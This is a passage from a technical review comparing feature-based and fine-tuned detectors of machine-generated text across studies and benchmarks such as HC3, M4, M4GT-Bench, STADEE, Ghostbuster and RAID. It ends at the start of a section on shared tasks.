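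Top-k sampling cuts off the tail of unlikely words, but it always keeps the same number. A list of 40 is too long after "the United States of", where one word is nearly certain, and too short after "she bought a", where hundreds of words would be reasonable. Nucleus sampling adapts the length of the list to the probabilities.

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of its own text and of human text. Human text was less predictable than text generated with top-k sampling but more predictable than text sampled from the full distribution, which explains several of the strange results below.

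Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared detectors on all three sampling methods in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019). For each method, they paired 250,000 excerpts from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with 250,000 excerpts of similar web text, and fine-tuned BERT to tell the two apart. They also trained logistic regressions on word counts and on histograms of word ranks, and asked university students to judge some of the excerpts after ten worked examples. The table gives accuracy on 192-token excerpts that began with one human-written word.

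| Detector | Top-k (k = 40) | Nucleus (p = 0.96) | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| Word counts | 79% | 60% | 59% |
| Word ranks in 50 groups | 69% | 54% | 54% |
| Word ranks in 4 groups | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| Total probability | 61% | 63% | 65% |
| Students | 64% | 77% | 71% |

A detector based on word counts came within 9 points of BERT on top-k text and trailed it by about 20 on text from the other two generation methods. At the first generated position, the 500 most common tokens made up 80 per cent of the top-k choices. In human text and text from the other two methods, it took at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share. Word counts easily pick up a difference like that, so a model that also uses context adds less.

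The students, by contrast, did worst on top-k text, because people notice odd or contradictory words and top-k sampling removes most of these. It also leaves an excess of common words, which is hard to see in one passage but obvious in word counts. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that improvements in sampling methods had mostly made the text better at fooling people, while introducing statistical abnormalities.

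The results for word ranks are oddly low. With k = 40, every word after the first comes from the generator's top 40, while people regularly choose words further down. Ippolito and colleagues computed the ranks with the same GPT-2 model, and one of their four rank groups covered words ranked below 100th. That group alone should have separated the two classes almost perfectly, so an accuracy of 52 per cent suggests a problem in the set-up. The table therefore probably exaggerates BERT's lead over likelihood features. Ippolito and colleagues noted that GLTR's creators had reported a much higher AUROC of 0.87 for rank features. They attributed this to the human texts in that earlier test, which were children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles and so differed from GPT-2's output in genre as well as authorship.

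Longer excerpts were also easier to classify. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, BERT's accuracy on text generated with nucleus sampling or by sampling from the full distribution rose from 55 per cent on the shortest excerpts to about 81 per cent on the longest. On top-k text, it was already above 80 per cent at 16 tokens.

BERT transferred badly between sampling methods. After training on top-k text, it scored 90.1 per cent on top-k text, 57.1 per cent on nucleus text and 43.8 per cent, worse than guessing, on text from the full distribution. Text from the full distribution is less predictable than human text, so a detector that has learned to treat predictable text as machine-written will rate it as more human than human text. The detector's average machine probability on the full-distribution test set fits this explanation, at only 14.5 per cent when half the set was machine text. Training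 on nucleus text was again the best compromise, with scores of at least 78 per cent on all three kinds of text.

### A detector built around known flaws

Fröhling and Zubiaga made the strongest early case for features in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*. They collected the flaws that earlier researchers had found in machine text and designed features to measure each one.

| Flaw | Some of the features |
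|---|---|
| Little variety in grammar and reference | Shares of each part of speech; names per sentence; length of the chains of words that refer to the same thing |
| Repetition | Share of distinct words; share of very common words; overlap of word sequences between neighbouring sentences |
| Lack of coherence | Changes in an entity's grammatical role between sentences; word pairs typical of human or machine text; information lost when the text is compressed |
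| Lack of purpose | Scores on word lists for topics, sentiment and opinion |

The role feature tracks each entity's role from one sentence to the next. In each sentence the entity is the subject, the object, something else, or absent, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible transitions, and the detector records how frequent each one is. In a coherent text, the main entities should keep returning in important roles. The compression feature is based on the idea that a text that stays on topic is redundant, so little is lost when a simplified version replaces its table of words and sentences.

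Fröhling and Zubiaga added readability scores, punctuation and plain counts, then fed all the features to a small neural network. They chose the network after logistic regression did much worse with the same features. On top-k text from the smallest GPT-2, for example, logistic regression scored 81.1 per cent and the network scored 92.3 per cent.

Fröhling and Zubiaga also tested their detectors on text from GPT-3 and Grover, a generator of news articles. The combined detector in the table feeds the outputs of the feature-based and TF-IDF detectors to another small network. Fröhling and Zubiaga quote the RoBERTa figures from Solaiman and colleagues.

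| Detector | GPT-2 1.5B, full distribution | GPT-2 1.5B, top-k | GPT-3 | Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 75.9% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 69.2% |
| TF-IDF | 71.0% | 91.5% | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Both combined | 78.2% | 92.4% | 78.6% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.6% | 99.1% | not tested | not tested |

TF-IDF did better than the designed features on top-k text and worse on text sampled from the full distribution. That makes sense if top-k sampling mainly distorts word frequencies. GPT-3 seemed no harder to detect than GPT-2, which surprised Fröhling and Zubiaga because GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. But the test set had only 402 texts, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, and the GPT-3 texts came from nucleus sampling with a fairly low p of 0.85.

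On text from the full distribution, the best combination was still 18 points behind RoBERTa. Some of this gap may come from length, since RoBERTa's test texts all had 510 tokens and many of the texts in the other test were shorter. Fröhling and Zubiaga preferred to compare their result with the 79 per cent that BERT had reached in the experiments of Ippolito and colleagues, and called their detector at least competitive. But BERT was given only 192 tokens per excerpt in those experiments, and the generator was half the size. On articles written by Grover, their detector came close to fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 detectors, which had scored 73.1 and 70.1 per cent in earlier work, but a fine-tuned version of Grover had scored 92.0 per cent.

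The groups of features performed unevenly when used separately. On full-distribution text from the largest GPT-2, the syntactic features reached 73.3 per cent, raw counts of characters, words and sentences 71.6 per cent, and the compression feature 68.1 per cent. Role transitions reached only 59.4 per cent and typical word pairs 55.4 per cent. These last two were meant to measure incoherence, the flaw readers complained about most, but they added little, which suggests that incoherence is much harder to measure than to identify.

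Fröhling and Zubiaga hoped that their detector could be a "first line-of-defense" when a company released a bigger model. It was cheap, ran on an ordinary computer, and didn't need retraining for every new model size. Their evidence that it could skip retraining was good as long as the sampling method stayed the same. A detector trained on top-k text from the smallest GPT-2 was 80.8 per cent accurate on top-k text from the largest, and one trained on the largest was 90.8 per cent accurate on the smallest.

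The detector failed when the sampling method changed. After training on top-k text from the largest GPT-2, it correctly classified only 38.2 per cent of the full-distribution texts. Its AUROC was 0.322, so it usually ranked human and machine texts in the wrong order, as BERT had. It also failed on the larger GPT-3, where detectors trained on the four GPT-2 collections scored between 46.8 and 53.7 per cent. One of them still had an AUROC of 0.769, so a badly placed threshold caused part of its low score.

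Training on all the collections together helped, especially after Fröhling and Zubiaga removed the word-pair feature, whose values depend on the training collection. Accuracy on GPT-3 then rose from 51.0 to 71.4 per cent.

### ChatGPT and the HC3 corpus

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about two months, *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, or HC3. Guo, Zhang and colleagues took questions that people had already answered online and entered each one into ChatGPT's website in a new conversation. The English part has 24,322 questions, 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. Most of the questions come from Reddit, and the rest cover medicine, finance, computer science and general knowledge. The Chinese part is about half as large. Researchers still use HC3, including Baidya and colleagues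 in their 2026 benchmark.

Guo and colleagues compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a logistic regression on GLTR's four rank groups, computed with a small GPT-2. They trained and tested each detector on whole answers and on single sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa, English | GLTR, English | RoBERTa, Chinese | GLTR, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Whole answers | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 89.6 |
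| Sentences | Sentences | 98.4 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| Whole answers | Sentences | 81.9 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 44.0 |

On whole English answers, a detector that used only the number of words in each of four groups did almost as well as RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model with 125 million weights. Answer length may have helped the simpler detector, because these counts rise with length and ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words while the human ones averaged 143, but RoBERTa could have used length too.

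The gap grew to 10 points on single sentences. A feature that averages over a text is less reliable when the text is short. Suppose that 70 per cent of the words in human answers and 80 per cent of those in ChatGPT's answers are in the top rank group. In a 200-word answer, the human share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a difference of 10 points stands out. In a 20-word sentence, the standard deviation is about 10 points, as large as the difference. RoBERTa has access to the words and their order, so a single phrase may be enough for it to classify a sentence correctly.

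To check whether RoBERTa had just memorised ChatGPT's habits, Guo and colleagues collected telltale phrases for both sides, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" for ChatGPT and "Nope" for people, and deleted every sentence that contained one. They then trained and tested the detectors again. On whole English answers, RoBERTa's F1 went from 99.82 to 99.79, and the GLTR detector's from 98.26 to 98.30. In Chinese, GLTR lost 3.1 points and RoBERTa 0.7. Training RoBERTa on filtered whole answers even raised its score on unfiltered English sentences from 81.9 to 87.2. Without filtering, it had apparently learned to rely on phrases that helped with whole answers but were missing from most single sentences. The list covered only phrases that people had noticed, so RoBERTa may have relied on others.

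### What the early results are worth now

Fine-tuned models outperformed feature-based detectors in every comparison in these studies that used the same texts for both. Their lead was small when the generator left strong traces in word frequencies or the texts were long, and large otherwise. But the feature-based detectors in these comparisons were weak, using word counts, rank histograms or four GLTR numbers. Fröhling and Zubiaga used a rich set of features but didn't fine-tune a model on their own texts, so by early 2023 none of these four studies had tested a carefully designed feature set against a fine-tuned model under equal conditions.

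The generators are also obsolete, and some of the features targeted flaws that newer models rarely show. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave the same essay question to 240 people and 30 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT. They counted the distinct words in every run of 50 words, treating forms of the same word as one. People averaged between 38 and 39, regardless of their education or whether English was their first language. GPT-3.5 averaged 41.3, GPT-4.5 44.2 and o4-mini 45.0. These models repeated words less than people did, and the difference was larger for the newer ones.

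Vocabulary was still a good cue in these essays. A support vector machine with four measures of lexical diversity labelled 70 of 72 test essays correctly. But the machine-written essays now had the more varied vocabulary, so a detector that had learned from GPT-2 to associate repetition with machines would have made systematic mistakes. Synonym use may have reversed too. Fröhling and Zubiaga expected generators to repeat an expression where a person would vary it, while *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links GPT-family text to excessive synonym substitution.

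The reversal has exceptions. In news writing, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that the output of instruction-tuned models from 2024 or earlier varied less in vocabulary and grammar than human articles or the output of older base models. The result also depends on whether one measures variety within a text or across many. Guo and colleagues found that people used a richer vocabulary than ChatGPT in every part of HC3, but they pooled the answers, which compares thousands of writers with one model. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) likewise reports that language models reuse the same phrases across a collection far more than people do. A detector that examines one document at a time can use this repetition only if a person has already identified the phrases or the detector has learned them in training.

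Sampling settings still affect detection with newer generators. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested text generated by Llama-3.2-3B with 37 settings. One measure of vocabulary variety was 95 for human text, 28 for machine text at a temperature of 0.5, which favours probable words, and 121 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A RoBERTa detector trained on text from temperatures above 1 was 52 per cent accurate on text from temperatures below 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95 per cent on each, but accuracy fell to 72 per cent on average when news articles from another source replaced the human test texts.

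## Benchmarks on familiar and unfamiliar text

In 2026, Baidya and colleagues compared a rich set of hand-designed features with a fine-tuned model on the same texts, which the early studies had not done. They trained one version of each detector on HC3 (ChatGPT) and another on ELI5 (Mistral-7B), then tested every version on both collections, using length-matched answers throughout.

### From ChatGPT to Mistral and back

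The table gives AUROC. The 22 features cover word and sentence length, vocabulary, punctuation, repetition and discourse words. The larger set has more than 60 features, adding parts of speech, parse-tree depth, readability formulas, stock phrases and the perplexity of each sentence under the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Detector | HC3 (familiar) | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
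| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 0.932 |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.931 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost, 60+ features | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Random forest, 60+ features | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Logistic regression, 60+ features | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.735 |
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
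| Logistic regression, 22 features | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| Support vector machine, 22 features | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.599 |

On familiar text, XGBoost with the larger feature set ties with RoBERTa. At the usual threshold of 0.5, XGBoost is more accurate (99.3 per cent against 96.8) because the fine-tuned models flagged too many human answers as machine-generated. ELECTRA's accuracy was only 86.4 per cent, despite its AUROC of 0.997.

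A tie like this needs a good list of features. In *Beyond Turing*, Adilazuarda (2024) gave XGBoost only four measurements (word length, sentence length, vocabulary richness and repetition) plus fastText vectors, which represent words by their spelling and typical neighbours. On English texts from the AuTexTification competition, XGBoost reached an F1 of 71.5 per cent, while a fine-tuned multilingual BERT reached 85.2. A very small fine-tuned BERT did worse than XGBoost, scoring 63.8.

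RoBERTa and XGBoost perform about equally on familiar text, but RoBERTa does better on unfamiliar text. When trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, RoBERTa puts 2.6 per cent of human–machine pairs in the wrong order (one minus the AUROC), compared with 13.7 per cent for XGBoost. In the other direction, the figures are 3.4 and 9.6 per cent. But RoBERTa is the best of five fine-tuned models. When trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, XGBoost nearly equals BERT and beats DeBERTa.

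The convolutional network's results cast doubt on the usual explanation for the gap, that training finds better features than people do. Like RoBERTa, the network learns which features to measure, but it has under 5 million weights and starts from random values instead of pretrained ones. Each of its filters scores every run of two to five tokens and passes on only the highest score. The network did as well as RoBERTa on familiar text but worse than XGBoost on unfamiliar text. If learning features were enough to explain the gap, it should have beaten XGBoost there too. RoBERTa's advantage more likely comes from pretraining on a huge body of other text, although the network is also far smaller and uses only the first 256 tokens.

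### What the larger feature set adds

The two random forests are almost the same classifier, so comparing them shows how much the extra features help. When the forests were trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, the extra features raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.885. Logistic regression gained nothing from them on unfamiliar text, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.673 when it was trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5. The extra features hold useful evidence, but logistic regression uses it poorly because it can only add the features up.

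Baidya and colleagues credit the better transfer to one feature, the coefficient of variation of sentence perplexity, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For three sentences with GPT-2 perplexities of 18, 20 and 22, the ratio is 0.08. For 15, 30 and 60 it is 0.53. Human answers tend to mix sentences that are easy and hard to predict, while answers from ChatGPT and Mistral are both evenly fluent, so the feature should still work when the generator changes from one to the other. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't include a version of XGBoost without the feature, so we don't know how much it contributes.

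Perplexity alone also did surprisingly well. Without any further training, the smallest GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5. XGBoost scored lower, at 0.904 and 0.863, when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other, even though its features included GPT-2's perplexities.

The median perplexities may explain this. In HC3, the median is 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's, while in ELI5 it is 40.4 for human answers and 18.0 for Mistral's. Machine text is more predictable in both, so a ranking by perplexity transfers well. A decision tree, however, learns fixed cut-offs. If it learned from HC3 that text with a perplexity above 16 is probably human, it would put more than half of Mistral's answers on the human side. Consistent with this, XGBoost gave ChatGPT's answers an average machine probability of 0.99 and Mistral's an average of 0.50.

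XGBoost's results are therefore weak evidence for traditional stylometry. Its strongest input comes from a neural language model, and the 22 features that don't need one transferred badly with every classifier.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

AUROC can reveal a ranking failure, in which human and machine scores overlap, but not a threshold failure, in which only the threshold is badly set. Suppose three human texts score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and three machine texts score 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. Every machine text scores higher than every human text, so AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all six texts and accuracy is 50 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.92 brings accuracy to 100 per cent, which no threshold could do if the scores overlapped.

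The scores from HC3 to ELI5 include both problems in different proportions.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Average score, human | Average score, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 79.7% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 88.4% | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa | 0.876 | 57.3% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost, 60+ features | 0.863 | 72.5% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

RoBERTa has the highest AUROC but not the highest accuracy. It caught nearly all the machine answers, but its accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of the human ones. XGBoost missed about half of the machine answers but rarely flagged human ones. A school might well prefer XGBoost here, despite its much lower AUROC, if the thresholds could not be changed.

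DeBERTa's loss figures make it doubtful that moving the threshold would fix its errors, even though they look like a threshold failure. Its average cross-entropy was 4.05. Nearly all of that comes from the 43 per cent of texts it got wrong, at about 9.5 per mistake, and a loss of 9.5 on a human text corresponds to a machine score of about 0.9999. A working threshold would have to separate scores that differ only in the fourth or fifth decimal place, and the order of such scores may not be stable. In a smaller test with 200 machine and 200 human texts from ELI5, Baidya and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.525 for the same detector, so its ranking was probably part of the problem.

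*MAGE* (Li, Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors on a collection that includes text from 27 generators. The best detector, a fine-tuned Longformer (an encoder for long documents), outperformed GLTR features and DetectGPT. In unfamiliar domains it still ranked texts well by how likely they were to be machine-written, but it labelled much of the human writing as machine-written. Li and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by resetting the threshold with a small sample from the new domain.

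### Limits of the exchange between HC3 and ELI5

Both the generator and part of the subject matter change between HC3 and ELI5, so the drop in a detector's score can't be attributed to either. The generators are also old, since HC3 contains ChatGPT's answers from its first weeks and the Mistral model dates from 2023. Baidya and colleagues also capped Mistral's answers at 150 tokens, and an answer that hits the cap breaks off mid-sentence. Either kind of detector could learn that cue, and matching texts by length doesn't remove it.

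In a separate test, Baidya and colleagues measured how well detectors trained on HC3 could tell human answers from those of five more generators, all open models, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion. The models answered 200 questions each from HC3 and ELI5. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 on HC3 questions but fell as low as 0.858 on ELI5 questions, for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They conclude that a new domain is a bigger obstacle than a new generator.

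They also had that small Qwen model rewrite machine texts to look more human. A light rewrite raised AUROC in nine of ten cases, perhaps because it added the model's own patterns to the text. A second, heavier rewrite lowered RoBERTa's AUROC on HC3 from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857.

Both experiments report results only for the fine-tuned models, not for XGBoost or the random forests, so the benchmark can't show how well feature-based detectors perform on rewritten text or on text from a new generator about familiar subjects.

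### One change at a time

M4 fills part of this gap, because Wang and colleagues varied the domain and the generator separately and included three feature-based detectors. One is a logistic regression on the 14 GLTR features. The other two are support vector machines. One uses stylistic counts, such as punctuation, function words and sentence length, and the other uses NELA, a set of features for style, complexity, bias, emotion and moral language designed to detect fake news.

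The table averages the accuracies from Wang and colleagues' appendix. In most cases, each detector was trained on about 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts and tested on 500 of each. The domains are Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv abstracts and PeerRead, a set of peer reviews. Davinci-003 is an OpenAI model from just before ChatGPT. The last column covers four generators on arXiv and Wikipedia.

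| Detector | Familiar text | New domain, ChatGPT | New domain, davinci-003 | New generator, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 97.6% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 97.0% |
| ELECTRA | 94.9% | 81.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| GLTR features | 90.6% | 88.2% | 69.0% | 79.0% |
| Stylistic features | 95.7% | 67.0% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| NELA features | 93.2% | 70.4% | 58.4% | 60.5% |

(The first three columns leave out tests on peer reviews. The precision and recall figures there imply that the fine-tuned models faced about three human reviews for every machine one, while the feature-based detectors faced equal numbers. Including those tests would not change which detector leads.)

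RoBERTa leads in the first and last columns, which is consistent with the common claim, but the two middle columns contradict it. In a new domain, GLTR features beat both fine-tuned models by at least 7 points, and on text from davinci-003, even simple stylistic counts did better than RoBERTa.

RoBERTa failed badly in new domains. After training on Wikipedia articles by people and ChatGPT, it labelled nearly everything as human, catching only 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's texts on WikiHow and no more than that on Reddit. After training on arXiv abstracts by people and davinci-003, it labelled most texts as machine-written. It caught at least 96 per cent of the machine texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit but also flagged 86 to 91 per cent of the human ones.

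Lopsided errors like these could come from a badly placed threshold, but Wang and colleagues report no AUROC that would settle it. In at least one case, the detector must also have ranked the texts badly. A RoBERTa detector trained on WikiHow was only 18.3 per cent accurate on Wikipedia, where it flagged about 71 per cent of the human articles and 8 per cent of ChatGPT's. Moving the threshold could not make this detector accurate, because it tended to score human articles as more machine-like than ChatGPT's.

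Scores with GLTR features also fell to between 45 and 50 per cent on Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit when the training texts were arXiv abstracts from davinci-003. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit was usually the best training set for other domains and that arXiv and PeerRead were the worst, which they attributed to the very specific style of academic writing.

The design of the tests may explain why RoBERTa handles new generators well but new domains badly. When only the generator changes, the human texts still come from the same source as in training. A detector that has learned to recognise human arXiv abstracts, and treats everything else as machine-written, will pass this test whichever model generated the machine abstracts. It will fail when the human texts come from another source. Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with LIME, a method that removes words from a text and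 records how the score changes. They concluded that the detectors relied on the distribution of words, but removing words is a poor way to find cues in spacing or line breaks.

### New generators with new human texts

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) added student essays, GPT-4 output and about 51,000 human texts in the follow-up benchmark, *M4GT-Bench*. They removed stray line breaks, web addresses and runs of commas from the new human texts, because these could reveal a text's source. The original human texts had many such artifacts. Annotators who tried to name the source of a text identified human writing partly by its double line breaks, leading spaces and missing paragraph breaks.

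In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on text from five of six generators and tested them on the sixth, across all domains. They drew the human half of the test set from the newly added texts. XLM-R, the second fine-tuned model, is a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

| Detector | All generators in training | Test generator left out, average of six | GPT-4 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
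| RoBERTa | 99.3% | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| XLM-R | 96.3% | 81.1% | 78.0% |
| GLTR features | 84.3% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Stylistic features | 84.9% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| NELA features | 75.3% | 65.9% | 76.3% |

When tested on generators they had not seen in training, RoBERTa lost 23 points and GLTR features lost 2. GLTR was then level with XLM-R and ahead of RoBERTa. On text from GPT-4, the strongest generator in the collection, GLTR was about 10 points ahead of both.

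The errors on GPT-4 support the idea that human texts were the problem. RoBERTa caught all of GPT-4's texts, but its precision of 70.8 per cent means that it wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of the human texts, compared with about 20 per cent for GLTR features. A model that had learned to recognise uncleaned human text would make these errors when the human texts were clean. This would also explain why the same kind of model scored 97 per cent on new generators in the first benchmark and 76 per cent in the second. However, no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of cleaning, so this explanation remains a guess.

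Both detectors did poorly on texts from the generator BLOOMz. RoBERTa caught only 60 per cent of them, and the detector using GLTR features caught 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues had suggested in M4 that BLOOMz's output differs from that of the other generators because its developers fine-tuned it mainly on data for language-processing tasks.

The fine-tuned models also do better on a harder task in the same benchmark, in which the detector must identify whether a person or one of six generators wrote a text from a domain missing from training. Random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Averaged over six domains, RoBERTa was right 63 per cent of the time, XLM-R 51 per cent and logistic regression on GLTR features 40 per cent. The stylistic and NELA features scored about 20 per cent. When every domain was in training, RoBERTa reached 97 per cent and the GLTR features 45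 per cent.

The 14 GLTR features therefore retain much of the information that distinguishes human from machine text, but rather little of what distinguishes one machine's text from another's. This fits the argument that a fixed list of features loses information. It also shows that the loss matters less for the simpler task of distinguishing human from machine text, where most of the lost detail may be specific to one collection of texts.

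### Measuring each token instead of the whole text

If word ranks transfer well but lose information when averaged over a document, a detector could keep the values for each token instead. *STADEE* (Chen and Liu, 2023) tests this on Chinese text. A small Chinese GPT-2 computes four numbers for every token: its probability, the logarithm of its rank, the entropy of the prediction at that position, and a cumulative probability. These numbers, with one row per token, go into a three-layer transformer trained from scratch, which never receives the words themselves.

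The cumulative probability is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that were more likely than the one the writer chose. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the writer picked the third, it is 0.8. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 never picks a token for which this sum is 0.9 or more, but people sometimes do. The sum therefore directly measures the trace left by nucleus sampling, at least if the scoring model resembles the generator.

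Chen and Liu compared their detector with a fine-tuned Chinese RoBERTa and a logistic regression on GLTR's rank groups. The table gives F1 scores. CNews is a collection of news articles in which a generator continued the opening words of human articles, and CPM is a Chinese language model.

| Training texts | Test texts | RoBERTa | GLTR | STADEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 (ChatGPT) | HC3 (ChatGPT) | 98.4 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
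| HC3, mixed subjects | CNews (ChatGPT) | 80.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 |
| HC3, finance | CNews (ChatGPT) | 73.6 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| HC3, medicine | CNews (ChatGPT) | 81.7 | 68.2 | 85.1 |
| HC3, psychology | CNews (ChatGPT) | 70.9 | 52.8 | 80.4 |
| HC3, law | CNews (ChatGPT) | 67.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| CNews (CPM) | HC3 (ChatGPT) | 76.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 |

RoBERTa leads by 11 points on familiar text but trails STADEE in every unfamiliar setting. STADEE, which keeps one row of measurements per token, also has a much higher F1 than GLTR in most settings, by as much as 28 points after training on psychology. That gain may not come only from the per-token rows, because STADEE also uses more kinds of measurement and a stronger classifier.

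Some of these wins are smaller than they look. The CNews test set began with 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts, and a detector that flagged everything in a balanced set would have an F1 of 66.7. After training on legal answers, none of the three detectors did much better than that. Chen and Liu also generated both news collections with nucleus sampling at 0.9, the method that their new feature targets. After training on mixed subjects, that feature alone reached 86.6 on CNews, slightly more than all four features together. They report no AUROC, so RoBERTa's lower scores might be partly due to the choice of threshold.

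The choice of classifier had little effect on the main result. After training on mixed subjects, an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step, scored 89.0 on CNews, and the transformer scored 86.4. How the features were represented mattered more. In a test on familiar text with rank as the only feature, taking the logarithm of rank raised F1 from 67.3 to 82.8, because raw ranks in the tens of thousands obscure the differences near the top of the list.

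*Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) automates a different part of the design, the search for useful features. It computes the probability of each token under several weak language models, from simple word frequencies to early versions of GPT-3. A search program then combines these lists of probabilities, for example by adding, dividing or comparing them, and reduces each result to one number, such as its maximum or average. It keeps the combinations that best separate human from machine text in the labelled training data. A logistic regression then classifies each text using these combinations and a few handcrafted features based on word length and the largest token probabilities. Verma and colleagues reported that Ghostbuster beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa on essays, news and stories when the test domain was left out of training.

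Whether these detectors count as successes for hand-designed features depends on which part of the design is considered. In STADEE, people chose the four measurements, and a neural network learned how to combine them along the text. That is too much learning for a feature-based detector as defined here, and STADEE is not fine-tuned either. Ghostbuster is closer to feature-based because its last step is a logistic regression on features with readable formulas. People designed a few of those features, and a search found the rest by combining inputs and operations that people had supplied.

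Both detectors are designed to give the classifier token probabilities and hardly anything else, so it can't learn that human answers in one collection mention Reddit or begin with a blank line. Withholding the words is not enough to make a detector transfer well, because the 22 features of Baidya and colleagues also withhold them and transfer badly. Token probabilities seem to be unusually useful information to keep. They come from a pretrained model, and if the explanation above is right, RoBERTa's advantage over the small convolutional network also comes from pretraining. In these benchmarks, nearly all the detectors that handled unfamiliar text best drew on pretraining in some way.

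### Newer generators

None of the generators in these benchmarks is newer than 2024. Updates to a single model do not always make a detector much less accurate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on ChatGPT's Reddit answers from March 2023, and it still had an F1 of 99.4 per cent on ChatGPT's answers from September. A new model family is a bigger change than an update, and many new families had appeared by the end of 2026.

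*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang, Trhlík and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the public test sets, with more than six million texts from 11 generators in eight domains, including versions the researchers altered to fool detectors. It compares detectors at a fixed false positive rate, which removes most threshold failures from the comparison. Among the openly available detectors, the zero-shot method Binoculars did best and clearly beat RoBERTa models that others had fine-tuned on GPT-2 or ChatGPT text. But Dugan and colleagues used those models without further training, so RAID's texts were unfamiliar to them in almost every respect. The original comparison included no model fine-tuned on RAID itself and no classifier trained on a long list of stylometric features, so it tests how well older detectors handle newer text more than it compares the two designs.

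Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, built a collection for this ageing problem. The training texts come from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the test texts come from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a paraphrasing model, with unseen arXiv papers as the human-written half. Their system takes a weighted average of scores from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a method like DetectGPT, and a random forest with five features, including vocabulary variety, variation in sentence length and parse-tree depth. They chose the weights that gave the best F1 on a validation set of student essays and text from GPT-3.5 and Mistral. These weights were usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the DetectGPT-like method and 0.15 for the random forest. They describe the random forest as weaker than RoBERTa on familiar text, but they kept it because it behaved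 differently on scientific writing and paraphrases.

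## Results from open competitions

In each of the benchmarks described so far, one group of researchers ran every detector and may have put more work into some than into others. In a shared task, a competition that researchers organise for one another, each detector has its own team, so fine-tuned and feature-based detectors can both have people working to improve them. The organisers release labelled texts for the teams to tune their systems on, then score the systems on test texts whose labels they have kept secret.

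Competitions don't compare the two kinds evenly, though, because teams choose their own methods, and a popular method gets more chances at a high score. If both kinds were equally good, with accuracies normally distributed around 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 50 fine-tuned entries would score about 86 per cent on average, and the best of five feature-based entries about 81. Teams also differ in computing power and extra training data, and some tests use familiar sources while others switch to a new genre.

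### AuTexTification 2023

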